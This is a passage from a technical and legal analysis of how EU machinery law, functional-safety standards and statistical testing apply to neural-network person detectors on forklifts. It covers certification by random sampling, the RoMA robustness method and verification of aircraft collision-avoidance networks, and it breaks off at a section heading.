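The detector in this example was trained on images before the sale, and its parameters stay fixed afterwards, as in most learned components. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a model with fixed parameters falls under Part A.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the regulation applies to a frozen network. In its view, the regulation targets the unpredictability that comes from learning, and a frozen network is also unpredictable because it responds to new situations in ways that nobody programmed. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming the experts. It also sells AI assurance services, so it would gain if more products needed outside assessment.

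The wording favours the opposite view, that a trained network is not necessarily self-evolving. The two entries mention both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, and *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats these as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, mentioning self-evolving behaviour would add nothing. Annex III, which contains the regulation's essential requirements, also requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which makes little sense for a network that never changes.

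But this narrow reading leaves the entries with very little to cover. Annex III also requires makers to prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, where the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. A brake that kept learning in the warehouse could hardly comply, since any update might make it miss somebody it used to detect. On the narrow reading, lawmakers would therefore have required outside assessment for products that are almost impossible to sell. The reasons for putting a category in Part A also apply to a frozen network. A court could adopt either reading, since the narrow one fits the wording better and the wide one fits the purpose better.

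The dispute matters most for a forklift maker that develops its own detector. Part B lists protective devices that detect people, so a company selling a frozen detector separately would still need a notified body unless harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standard appears to cover learned detection. In April 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it would attach restrictions to older standards where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. But an ordinary forklift is not in Annex I, so if frozen models fall outside Part A, its maker can build in its own detector and assess the whole truck without a notified body.

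The Commission's guide to the regulation will not be binding, but it could settle in practice how the regulation treats frozen models. According to the Machinery Experts Group's progress report, *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025), a subgroup of 41 experts on AI safety functions had until January 2026 to produce first drafts. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a vendor of CE-marking software, reports that four chapters on other subjects came out in October 2026. The editors had still not fully approved the drafts on AI. Forklift makers may therefore have to apply the regulation in January 2027 without an official view on frozen models.

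### What replaces the AI Act's requirements

After the amendment, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to machinery, mainly the classification rule in Article 6(1) and the rules on testing in real-world conditions. To replace the others, the European Union's Omnibus obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own obligations for products begin.

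The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect four further articles, on quality management, the storage of automatic logs, the monitoring of products in use and the reporting of serious incidents. Their level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's. The word "reflect" seems to leave the Commission some room to adapt the wording, so the delegated acts could be more or less specific about person detection than the AI Act is.

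Makers can meanwhile rely on harmonised standards and common specifications adopted under the AI Act. If a forklift's detector complies with them, authorities presume that it meets the requirements for high-risk AI in Annex III. This arrangement lasts until machinery law has its own AI standards or common specifications, which may be well after August 2028.

So far it offers makers very little, because the first such standard, which IBF Solutions lists as cited on 14 October 2026, covers only quality management. In January 2025 the Commission also requested machinery standards for AI safety features. Three months later, the representative of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The representative suggested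 this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

### The unions' objection and the industry's case

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) presents the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift much like the one in this example. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act had clear rules for such systems, while the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". Nobody yet knows how completely the delegated acts will carry over the AI Act's safeguards.

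They overstate the gap somewhat. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's obligations for all regulated products to August 2028, so forklift makers would not have had to meet them earlier even if machinery had stayed under the Act. The Machinery Regulation also has rules for self-evolving machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep those records for a year. The records would help in the situation Ståhl and Romani describe. But if a frozen model is not self-evolving, these rules do not apply to it, and the unions' criticism is much more accurate.

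The unions have a stronger point about delay. If machinery had stayed where it was, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically from 2 August 2028. Now they will apply only if the Commission has adopted the delegated acts and neither the Parliament nor the Council has objected. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot fill the gap, because they set out how to meet a legal requirement and cannot create one.

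Workers may also lose a safeguard. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but it no longer applies to machinery and is not on the list for the delegated acts. General EU workplace safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, but that duty is less specific.

The argument for the move is that two laws would otherwise have regulated the same component. Ståhl and Romani write that parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance, as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive. The Omnibus recitals give similar reasons, citing possible overlaps and the specific nature of the sector. The overlap was also a practical problem. In April 2025, Ireland asked in the expert group whether makers would need one notified body for the machine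 and another for the AI, and the Commission could not yet answer.

Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. It did let manufacturers include its risk and quality procedures in their existing ones, which would have reduced paperwork. But a single set of requirements still seems easier to follow, and people who know forklifts are better placed to write it. Whether workers lose protection will depend mostly on how strict the delegated acts are.

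### Performance levels

The Machinery Regulation sets no failure rate for the brake. Annex III requires that errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". No learned detector can meet that requirement if every missed detection counts as such an error. But if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the annex requires the manufacturer to get as close to it as possible.

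Engineers usually quantify this with ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. It grades safety functions from performance level a to e, each with a range of dangerous failures per hour, much like the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508.

To find the required level, the maker considers how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. A forklift can kill, so the severity is high. The result is level d if people often cross its path but can usually get out of the way, or if they are rarely in its path but have little chance of escape. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, also requires level d for detecting people.

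The table's last column gives the upper end of each band as a miss rate, assuming one person an hour enters the truck's path.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Largest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 people |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000,000 |

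If the detector misses one per cent of the people it encounters, and it encounters one person an hour, the brake fails dangerously 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for level d. A truck that runs 2,000 hours a year would fail to brake for about twenty people a year, whereas the limit corresponds to one such failure in 500 years.

The risk assessment already assumes that pedestrians can usually step aside, so the maker would be counting this twice by arguing that most misses hurt nobody. Without that assumption, a truck whose path people often cross would need level e. The maker has a better argument if the driver is the main protection and the brake only assists, which may justify a lower level. However, even level a requires a failure rate 100 times lower than this detector's.

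### Detection capability and the role of the AI

The comparison with level d needs qualifying because the failure rate in ISO 13849-1 mainly covers hardware faults. A laser scanner certified to level d can miss people even when nothing is broken. The standard for laser scanners therefore separately specifies what an intact scanner must detect, using test objects of a given size and darkness.

IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, extends this approach to safety sensors that existing product standards do not fully cover. The maker defines what the sensor has to detect, such as a whole person or an arm, and under which conditions of range, light and dust. The maker must then show that detection is dependable under those conditions, and the requirements are stricter for higher-risk uses.

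The standards can cover learned detectors because they require the maker to show how well the sensor detects people as well as how rarely its electronics fail. But this evidence is harder to produce for a neural network. Engineers know from physics that dark cloth reflects little light, so they can test a laser scanner on dark cloth. They can't derive a network's worst case in the same way, and it may reliably detect people in dark coats but miss someone carrying a large box.

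ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) combines its three technology classes with usage levels that describe the AI's role. At level A1, the AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. At A2, it is part of such a system but cannot make these decisions, for example because it only supplies diagnostic information. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly, and at level D, the design prevents the AI from affecting that function.

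The forklift's detector is at A1, the most demanding level for a technology that is probably in Class II at best. The maker would have to identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. If no such methods exist, the network is in Class III, and the report describes no way to use it as the brake's only means of detecting people.

TR 5469, published in 2024, contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is supposed to add them. The first part of TS 22440 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage normally needs at least one more vote, so a forklift maker preparing for January 2027 will probably have to work with TR 5469 and unfinished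 drafts of TS 22440.

### Why more camera images help less than expected

A camera takes many images of each person, so the maker might argue that one per cent is the miss rate for a single image and that the brake fails only if the network misses the person in every image. Multiplying the rates would give a chance of three misses in a row of 0.01³, or one in a million, which is the limit for level d at one person an hour. For ten images, the chance would be 10⁻²⁰.

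The multiplication is valid only if a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Someone crouching behind a pallet in the first image is still crouching there in the third, so a network that missed them the first time will probably miss them again.

Suppose the network misses 0.5 per cent of people in every image because of their posture or clothing, and misses everyone else at random in about 0.5 per cent of images. The average miss rate per image is still one per cent. After three images the random misses have almost disappeared, but the truck still fails to brake for the 0.5 per cent of people who are always missed. That is 5,000 times the limit for level d, and using a hundred images instead of three would not reduce it.

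More generally, let *q* be the chance that the network misses a particular person in one image. If the misses for that person are independent from one image to the next, the chance of missing the person in all *n* images is *qⁿ*. The brake's miss rate is the average of *qⁿ* over all the people it encounters. This is never smaller than the *n*th power of the average *q*, and it is much larger if *q* is close to one for a few people. How often the truck will fail to brake therefore can't be calculated from the average miss rate per image alone.

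Misses are rarely as persistent as in this example. The person walks, the truck gets closer and the view changes, so the true figure usually lies somewhere between the two calculations. To find it, the maker has to count encounters instead of images, and count an encounter as a success only if the network reacted while the truck could still stop. To support a miss rate below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, the maker would need about three million independent encounters without a miss. If each truck met one person an hour, 500 trucks running 2,000 hours a year would need three years to collect them.

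### A conventional sensor beside the learned one

The usual remedy is to give the safety function to a conventional sensor. A laser scanner near the floor can monitor a zone in front of the truck and trigger the brake when anything enters it, whether a person or a pallet. If the scanner reduces the risk enough by itself, the truck is acceptably safe even when the network misses people. The network can still be useful, for example by slowing the truck early when it detects someone further away. Under TR 5469, the network's usage level changes from A1 to C, or to D if the maker can show that the network cannot interfere with the scanner.

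This idea is well established. *AI at work* notes that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI simply referred makers of safety-critical systems to classic safety functions such as light barriers. Researchers are also working on architectures that allow AI elsewhere in the machine. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes one that the German institute developed for Hitachi to let industrial robots use AI-based controls safely. Most factory robots follow fixed programs and cannot adjust when material quality varies.

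The disadvantage is that the scanner stops the truck for pallets as well as people. Its zone must also cover the whole stopping distance, which can force the truck to drive slowly in narrow aisles. Makers want learned detectors partly to avoid unnecessary stops for pallets, so they may be tempted to let the network override the scanner whenever the network classifies an object as a pallet. Neither sensor would then protect a person whom the network misclassified as a pallet. The network would be back at level A1, and its one per cent miss rate would matter again.

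Some designs can reach the target only by using both sensors. If the network misses one person in 100, the scanner misses one in 10,000, and these misses are independent, both sensors miss one person in a million. But dark clothing can weaken both the scanner's signal and the contrast in the camera image. If the network misses one in ten of the people the scanner misses, the truck fails to brake for one person in 100,000, which is ten times the limit for level d. Makers can reduce this problem by choosing sensors that use different physical principles, but they still have to test how often both miss the same person.

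### What has been certified

Conventional sensors are also improving. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, June 2026) reports on a certified sensor for robots that share their space with people. Ultrasound does not depend on lighting or the colour of clothes, so such a sensor could complement a camera well. Its certification shows that assessors will accept a new way of measuring where an object is, but not that they would accept a neural network's judgement that the object is a person.

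It is unclear whether anyone had certified a learned safety function for machinery by late 2026. The notified bodies had a working group on AI safety features by April 2025, but they had not yet decided how to organise the assessments.

Buyers should check what a certificate covers. A camera's certificate might cover its electronics and its connection to the brake but not person recognition, which the maker offers as an assistance feature outside the safety function. The maker could then truthfully advertise both "AI person detection" and "performance level d" for the same truck, even though no assessor has examined how many people the network misses.

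## A proposal to certify by random testing against a fixed failure probability

An assessor could estimate how often a forklift's network misses people by running it on randomly chosen moments from the working day of real warehouses and counting the misses. In the position paper *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms proposed making this kind of test the core of every conformity assessment for AI in Europe. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act at the time. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine learning researchers in Austria, and Doms manages AI services at TÜV Austria, a certification company that would gain business from the proposal.

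Nessler and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate in advance how a large network will behave, because slightly different training settings can produce a very different network. A network can also handle three or four similar inputs correctly and fail on the next. They conclude that only measurements on random samples can show how well a network works, much as randomised trials show whether a drug works. They make an exception for the few cases where engineers can formally specify the right behaviour and prove that the network meets the specification.

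### What the maker would have to provide

The maker would start by defining the distribution of use, meaning the situations the component will encounter and how often each will occur. No formula can capture this for real warehouses, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of how to draw one random sample. For the forklift, the procedure might be to choose a customer's warehouse at random, then a truck and a working hour, and record the next person who enters the truck's path. The description must also cover technical details such as the camera's resolution, and engineers outside the company must be able to interpret it as the company does.

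This is hard when the truck is new and has no customers yet. The maker has to guess which warehouses will buy it, and the test cannot reveal a wrong guess. Nessler and colleagues call such gaps between the data and the real world an unsolved problem for certification.

The maker would then derive the minimum performance from the risk analysis by deciding what risk is tolerable and calculating the highest failure probability the component may have. This reverses the usual order, in which engineers take a part's failure rate as given and calculate the risk from it. Suppose a lift company accepts that its learned door sensor will overlook one person in ten years. If the doors close near 100 people a day, that is 365,000 people in ten years, so the sensor may miss at most one in 365,000.

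The test must use samples drawn independently from the distribution after training has ended. No information about these samples may have reached the training process, either through related data or through the engineers' knowledge. If the training images come from a warehouse's Monday shift and the test images from its Tuesday shift, both probably show the same workers in the same jackets, and the result will look too good.

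Testers may draw difficult situations more often than they occur in use, as long as the calculation corrects for this. If a detector misses far more people at night, they could test it on 1,000 people by day and 1,000 at night, even though only one in ten people walks past at night. They would then calculate the overall miss rate by giving the day rate a weight of 0.9 and the night rate a weight of 0.1. The estimate of the night rate would be more precise than one from a purely random sample of 2,000.

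### Why fixed test sets stop working

Nessler and colleagues oppose certifying products with a fixed collection of test images. Once a company's sales depend on a particular set of images, they argue, nobody can rule out that information about those images will leak into the training. They accept fixed collections in research, where scientists use them to compare training methods. A standards committee might prefer to use one good collection for every product because it would be cheaper and buyers could compare the results.

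Leakage can happen without cheating. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a detector that each miss one per cent of people, though not the same people. On a fixed set of 1,000 people, the versions miss ten on average, but the luckiest will probably miss five or fewer. The company submits that version and reports a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, although it is no better than the other nineteen. On a fresh sample, its miss rate would return to about one per cent. Keeping the test images secret would slow leakage, but each pass or fail would still give the company some information about them.

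The accuracy benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage will have this problem if they are public image collections. A common procedure for drawing new samples would avoid it, but each assessment would then require collecting and labelling new data.

### Whether training data should be representative

Nessler and colleagues also reject the idea that representative training data makes a component fair or accurate. Training does not give every example equal influence on the result, so a network can perform badly for a group that appears in the data in the right proportion. Developers often get better results by departing from the real proportions, for example by adding artificial images or extra images of rare situations. Nessler and colleagues call rules that restrict such changes "at best futile and at worst counterproductive", and argue that assessors should judge only the finished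 model.

The proposal is right that a good training set proves little about the finished component, but it goes too far in dismissing checks on the training set. Suppose one person in 5,000 uses a wheelchair. A random test of 3,000 people will probably include no wheelchair users, so a detector that misses all of them could easily pass. An examiner who looks through the training images and finds no wheelchairs has found a likely problem with little effort. The better remedy is a separate limit on the failure probability for wheelchair users, which the proposal allows, but testing against a limit as strict as the overall one requires thousands of images of them.

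### Which complaints the final AI Act answers

Nessler and colleagues complained that the draft Act demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality. Article 9 of the final text partly addresses this by requiring tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has fixed beforehand. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a very similar sentence, so the criticism was somewhat unfair. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and the Act does not explicitly require it to be derived from the risk analysis.

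Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still about procedures and documents. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) sorts the 87 requirements into 40 about processes, 20 about documentation and 27 that address risks specific to AI. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about processes.

The final text of the Act still does not require random sampling. It also keeps the phrase "sufficiently representative", which Nessler and colleagues consider meaningless for test data unless the data is drawn at random from a defined distribution. They also wanted the law to distinguish between models that stay fixed, models that developers update regularly and models that keep learning by themselves. The Act has a rule on feedback loops for the last kind but does not base its requirements on the distinction.

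A notified body could still put much of the proposal into practice by using fresh random samples whenever it has to run its own tests.

### How many tests without a failure

Let *p* be the failure probability, the chance that the component gives a dangerously wrong output on one random input. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*, *n* must be large enough that this chance is 5 per cent or less. A component with a failure probability of exactly *p* would then pass at most one time in twenty, and a worse one less often.

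Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The exact number of tests is 2,995 for a limit of one failure in 1,000 and 29,956 for one in 10,000. The same rule gives the three million encounters that the forklift maker would need for a limit of one in a million.

Confidence of 95 per cent does not mean that this particular component has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Calculating that chance requires an estimate made before the test, as in Bayesian updating.

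A component that meets the limit can still fail this test. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the component's true failure probability is one in 10,000, it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a component much better than the limit, or a test plan that allows one or two failures.

### What one failure costs

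When a test does produce failures, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the highest failure probability at which a result this good or better would still have a 5 per cent chance. For one observed failure, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The left side adds the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one. With one failure in 2,995 tests, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.0016, so the maker can no longer claim a failure probability of at most one in 1,000. To allow one failure and still support that claim, the maker needs to plan for 4,742 tests from the start.

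| Failures allowed | Tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

The extra tests make good components less likely to fail certification. With one failure allowed in 4,742 tests, a component whose true failure rate is one in 10,000 fails certification only about 8 per cent of the time.

The maker has to choose the plan before testing. Suppose a company runs 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 4,742. A component exactly at the limit passes this two-step procedure about 7.6 per cent of the time, so the confidence level is no longer 95 per cent. The problem is worse if a company submits ten versions that are all exactly at the limit and each gets its own test, because there is then a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. A certification scheme therefore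 has to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Where testing runs out

These numbers are manageable for many products. If someone needs ten seconds to check each image, 29,956 tests take about 83 hours. But aviation authorities require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion flight hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft 342,000 years of continuous flight, or a fleet of 10,000 aircraft 34 years.

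Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the workarounds that engineers had proposed for this problem in conventional software. They assumed an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies of such a system were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

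One proposed shortcut was to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, removing faults reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at this rate of improvement, the program would meet the requirement once programmers had removed 23 faults, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

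Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. And if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. The same objection applies to two neural networks trained on different data.

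Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also describes the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

A computer can test a learned component on recorded inputs much faster than they occurred, an advantage that Butler and Finelli discuss only for slow systems. At 1,000 images a second, a network could process three billion in about five weeks. But somebody still has to collect three billion independent situations and determine the right answer for each. At ten seconds per image, checking them would take one person about 950 years without a break. Developers of driverless cars face the same problem, except that they count miles instead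 of images.

Testing is still worthwhile where the target is within reach. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measuring it, so a company that only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Random testing seems well suited to limits between one in 1,000 and perhaps one in 100,000. For stricter limits, another part of the product has to provide some of the safety, as the laser scanner does on the forklift.

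### A threshold set by an authority

Nessler and colleagues leave open who decides the minimum performance. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give this decision to a public authority. In the first stage, the authority fixes an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, meaning the range of variation, such as sensor noise, that the component must handle. In the second stage, the developer uses statistical software to show that the failure probability within this domain is below the limit. The software needs only the model's outputs, so the developer does not have to reveal the model's internals.

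The first stage is the best part of the proposal. Levy and Perl compare the allowed failure probability to a speed limit, which also reflects how many accidents society accepts in exchange for mobility. A public limit would prevent a careless company from choosing a looser one than its competitors, as the AI Act currently allows. Levy and Perl note that no major jurisdiction has started to set such limits, and they call for public deliberation on them.

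### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The second stage uses *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), a method for measuring how robust a network is to small random changes to its input. RoMA starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 copies with slightly different pixel values. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure only if this score exceeds a threshold such as 60 per cent, on the reasoning that a system can warn its operator when the network is less confident.

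If one copy in a million fails, a sample of 1,000 copies will almost never include a failure. RoMA therefore extrapolates by fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores and calculating how much of the curve lies above the threshold. In an example from Levy and Katz, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gave a robustness score of 95.91 per cent, meaning that about 4 per cent of such copies should fail.

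This works only if the scores follow a bell curve. RoMA checks this with the Anderson-Darling test, which is especially sensitive to extreme values. In an experiment with 10,000 small photographs, the scores passed for fewer than 13 per cent of the images. When the scores fail, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a suitable power to bring the distribution closer to a bell curve, and then repeats the test. If the scores fail again, RoMA gives no result, which happened in 18 per cent of runs in one experiment and almost 10 per cent in another.

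*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method from single images to whole categories. The tool draws images from a category, skips those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on each of the rest and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a limit on how far the average is likely to be from its true value. In the paper's experiment, with 100 images from each of ten categories, the average scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes.

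The symbol δ has a different meaning in each paper. It is a confidence threshold in RoMA, a difference between confidence scores in gRoMA, and the acceptable failure probability in Levy and Perl's first stage.

### The comparison with exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checks RoMA's accuracy by comparing it with an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller regions until it has computed the exact share of inputs that violate a requirement. The algorithm finished within 24 hours for six small artificial networks.

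| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 3 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 4 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 5 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 6 | 95.35% | 95.41% |

The estimates are within one percentage point of the exact values, which is good for such a fast method, but these networks fail on at least a tenth of their inputs. Levy and Perl cite the small error as confirmation that RoMA can provide the assurance safety-critical systems need, although one percentage point is ten million times their aviation-style limit of one in a billion. Four of the six estimates are also below the true failure rate, so RoMA's raw output is not an upper bound.

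The researchers also tested five networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which are closer to a real safety application. RoMA gave results in under 16 minutes, but the exact algorithm timed out on all five, so nobody knows how accurate those results are.

### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They adopt the aviation figure of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each share by how often the disturbance occurs. If glare is present one per cent of the time, the brake may fail 100 times as often during glare as under a disturbance that has the same share but is always present.

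The paper then describes how the developer would run gRoMA on images of pedestrians, but it doesn't name a network or report any measurements, such as a sample size or failure rate. It calls the example a structured proof of concept and acknowledges that a full validation would need a real system. Its conclusion nevertheless presents the framework as having produced a concrete certificate for a braking system.

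The units also differ, because the limit is a rate per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misclassified image could cause a dangerous failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. A real braking system combines many images before it acts, so the limit per image would be less strict, but the developer would have to work out by how much.

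### Whether the bound is "definitive"

Levy and Perl write that their tools compute a "definitive" upper bound on the system's true failure rate. But in a section on threats to validity, they acknowledge that the scores may not be normally distributed and that sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness. These problems seem more serious than Levy and Perl suggest.

With 1,000 altered copies of an image, the most extreme score is usually a little over three standard deviations from the average. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to about six. RoMA has no data between the two and relies on the assumed bell curve there. Passing the Anderson-Darling test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from that curve. If one altered copy in 100,000 makes the network behave completely differently, the sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and RoMA could report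 a failure probability of one in a billion when the true one is 10,000 times higher.

If the scores are not normally distributed even after the transformation, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until they are, and marking the rest as uncertified. But the authority chose the original domain because the product will encounter those inputs, so a brake certified only for light glare would still have to work in strong glare.

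Hoeffding's inequality does not rely on a bell curve, but it requires far more data. Levy and Perl note that developers can use it to calculate the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but they do not give the result. For scores between 0 and 1, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every image gets a perfect score. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. A plain test without failures would need 500 million times fewer images, but that is still 4.6 billion, which is also impractical.

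The gRoMA experiment used only 100 images per category and allowed an error of five percentage points. If the scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the inequality only limits the chance that the average is at least that much too high to at most 61 per cent. The researchers reported a chance below 0.16 per cent for every category because they assumed that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average. They estimated the standard deviation from the same images, so a few very fragile images outside the sample could invalidate the result.

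RoMA measures how often small changes to an image turn a correct answer into a confidently wrong one. It leaves out images that the network gets wrong from the start, so even a perfectly calculated score would not give a buyer or regulator the overall failure rate they need. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3 per cent of ordinary test images, yet every category scored above 99.5 per cent for robustness. If a forklift's detector missed one person in a hundred but small changes to the image never altered its answers, it would get a perfect robustness score, and the forklift would still fail to brake for the people it missed.

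RoMA is still useful during development. It needs few labelled images, because each altered copy keeps the original's label, and it shows where a network is fragile. In the 2021 experiment, altered images of cats led to confident errors more than four times as often as altered images of trucks. For certification, it would be better to combine Levy and Perl's public threshold with the random test that Nessler and colleagues propose, which counts every miss and, like RoMA, does not need access to the model's internals.

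### Certificates already on sale

TÜV Austria offers a certificate called Trusted AI, which it describes as the world's first certification scheme for machine learning. The company developed the audit catalogue with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, where Hochreiter and Nessler work. The catalogue originated in a white paper by Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. The company started with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, because such models have clearly defined tasks.

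According to Nessler and colleagues, the scheme was the only one on the market in 2023 that assessed the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. They had used it in several pilot projects, and report that even advanced developers found it hard to document the three elements well enough for certification. The catalogue also covers matters that a random test cannot measure, such as data protection and accessibility. In a later white paper on the scheme, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) write that there are still few practical ways to certify AI in safety-critical applications.

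The certificate confirms that an application is robust, safe and suitable for defined uses. It is voluntary, does not replace the conformity assessment that EU law requires and creates no presumption of conformity. A buyer should ask for the distribution the testers sampled, the failure probability they tested against, the number of tests and the confidence level. "Safe for use in warehouses" could mean a miss rate below one in 100 or below one in 10,000, and the stricter claim takes about a hundred times as many tests.

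Certificates of this kind also need updating when the model is retrained. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes another scheme, from a joint project of universities and companies, that builds the assessment into the software developers use to manage requirements and update models. This can automate much of the paperwork, but someone still has to collect new samples for each version.

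## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

Random testing can estimate how often a learned component fails. For a few components, engineers can instead prove that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated range. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close.

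Large commercial aircraft already carry an older system, TCAS, which engineers developed in response to midair collisions. For its successor, ACAS X, developers used computer optimisation to find the best advice for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The unmanned version stores the results in a lookup table. Its seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The table gives a score to each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict, a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn.

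The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate it. They divided two inputs, the previous advice and the time to loss of vertical separation, into 45 combinations of values and trained a small network for each. Together the networks need less than 3 MB. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then tried to prove that these networks behave sensibly (*Reluplex*, 2017).

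### Why aviation is a hard case

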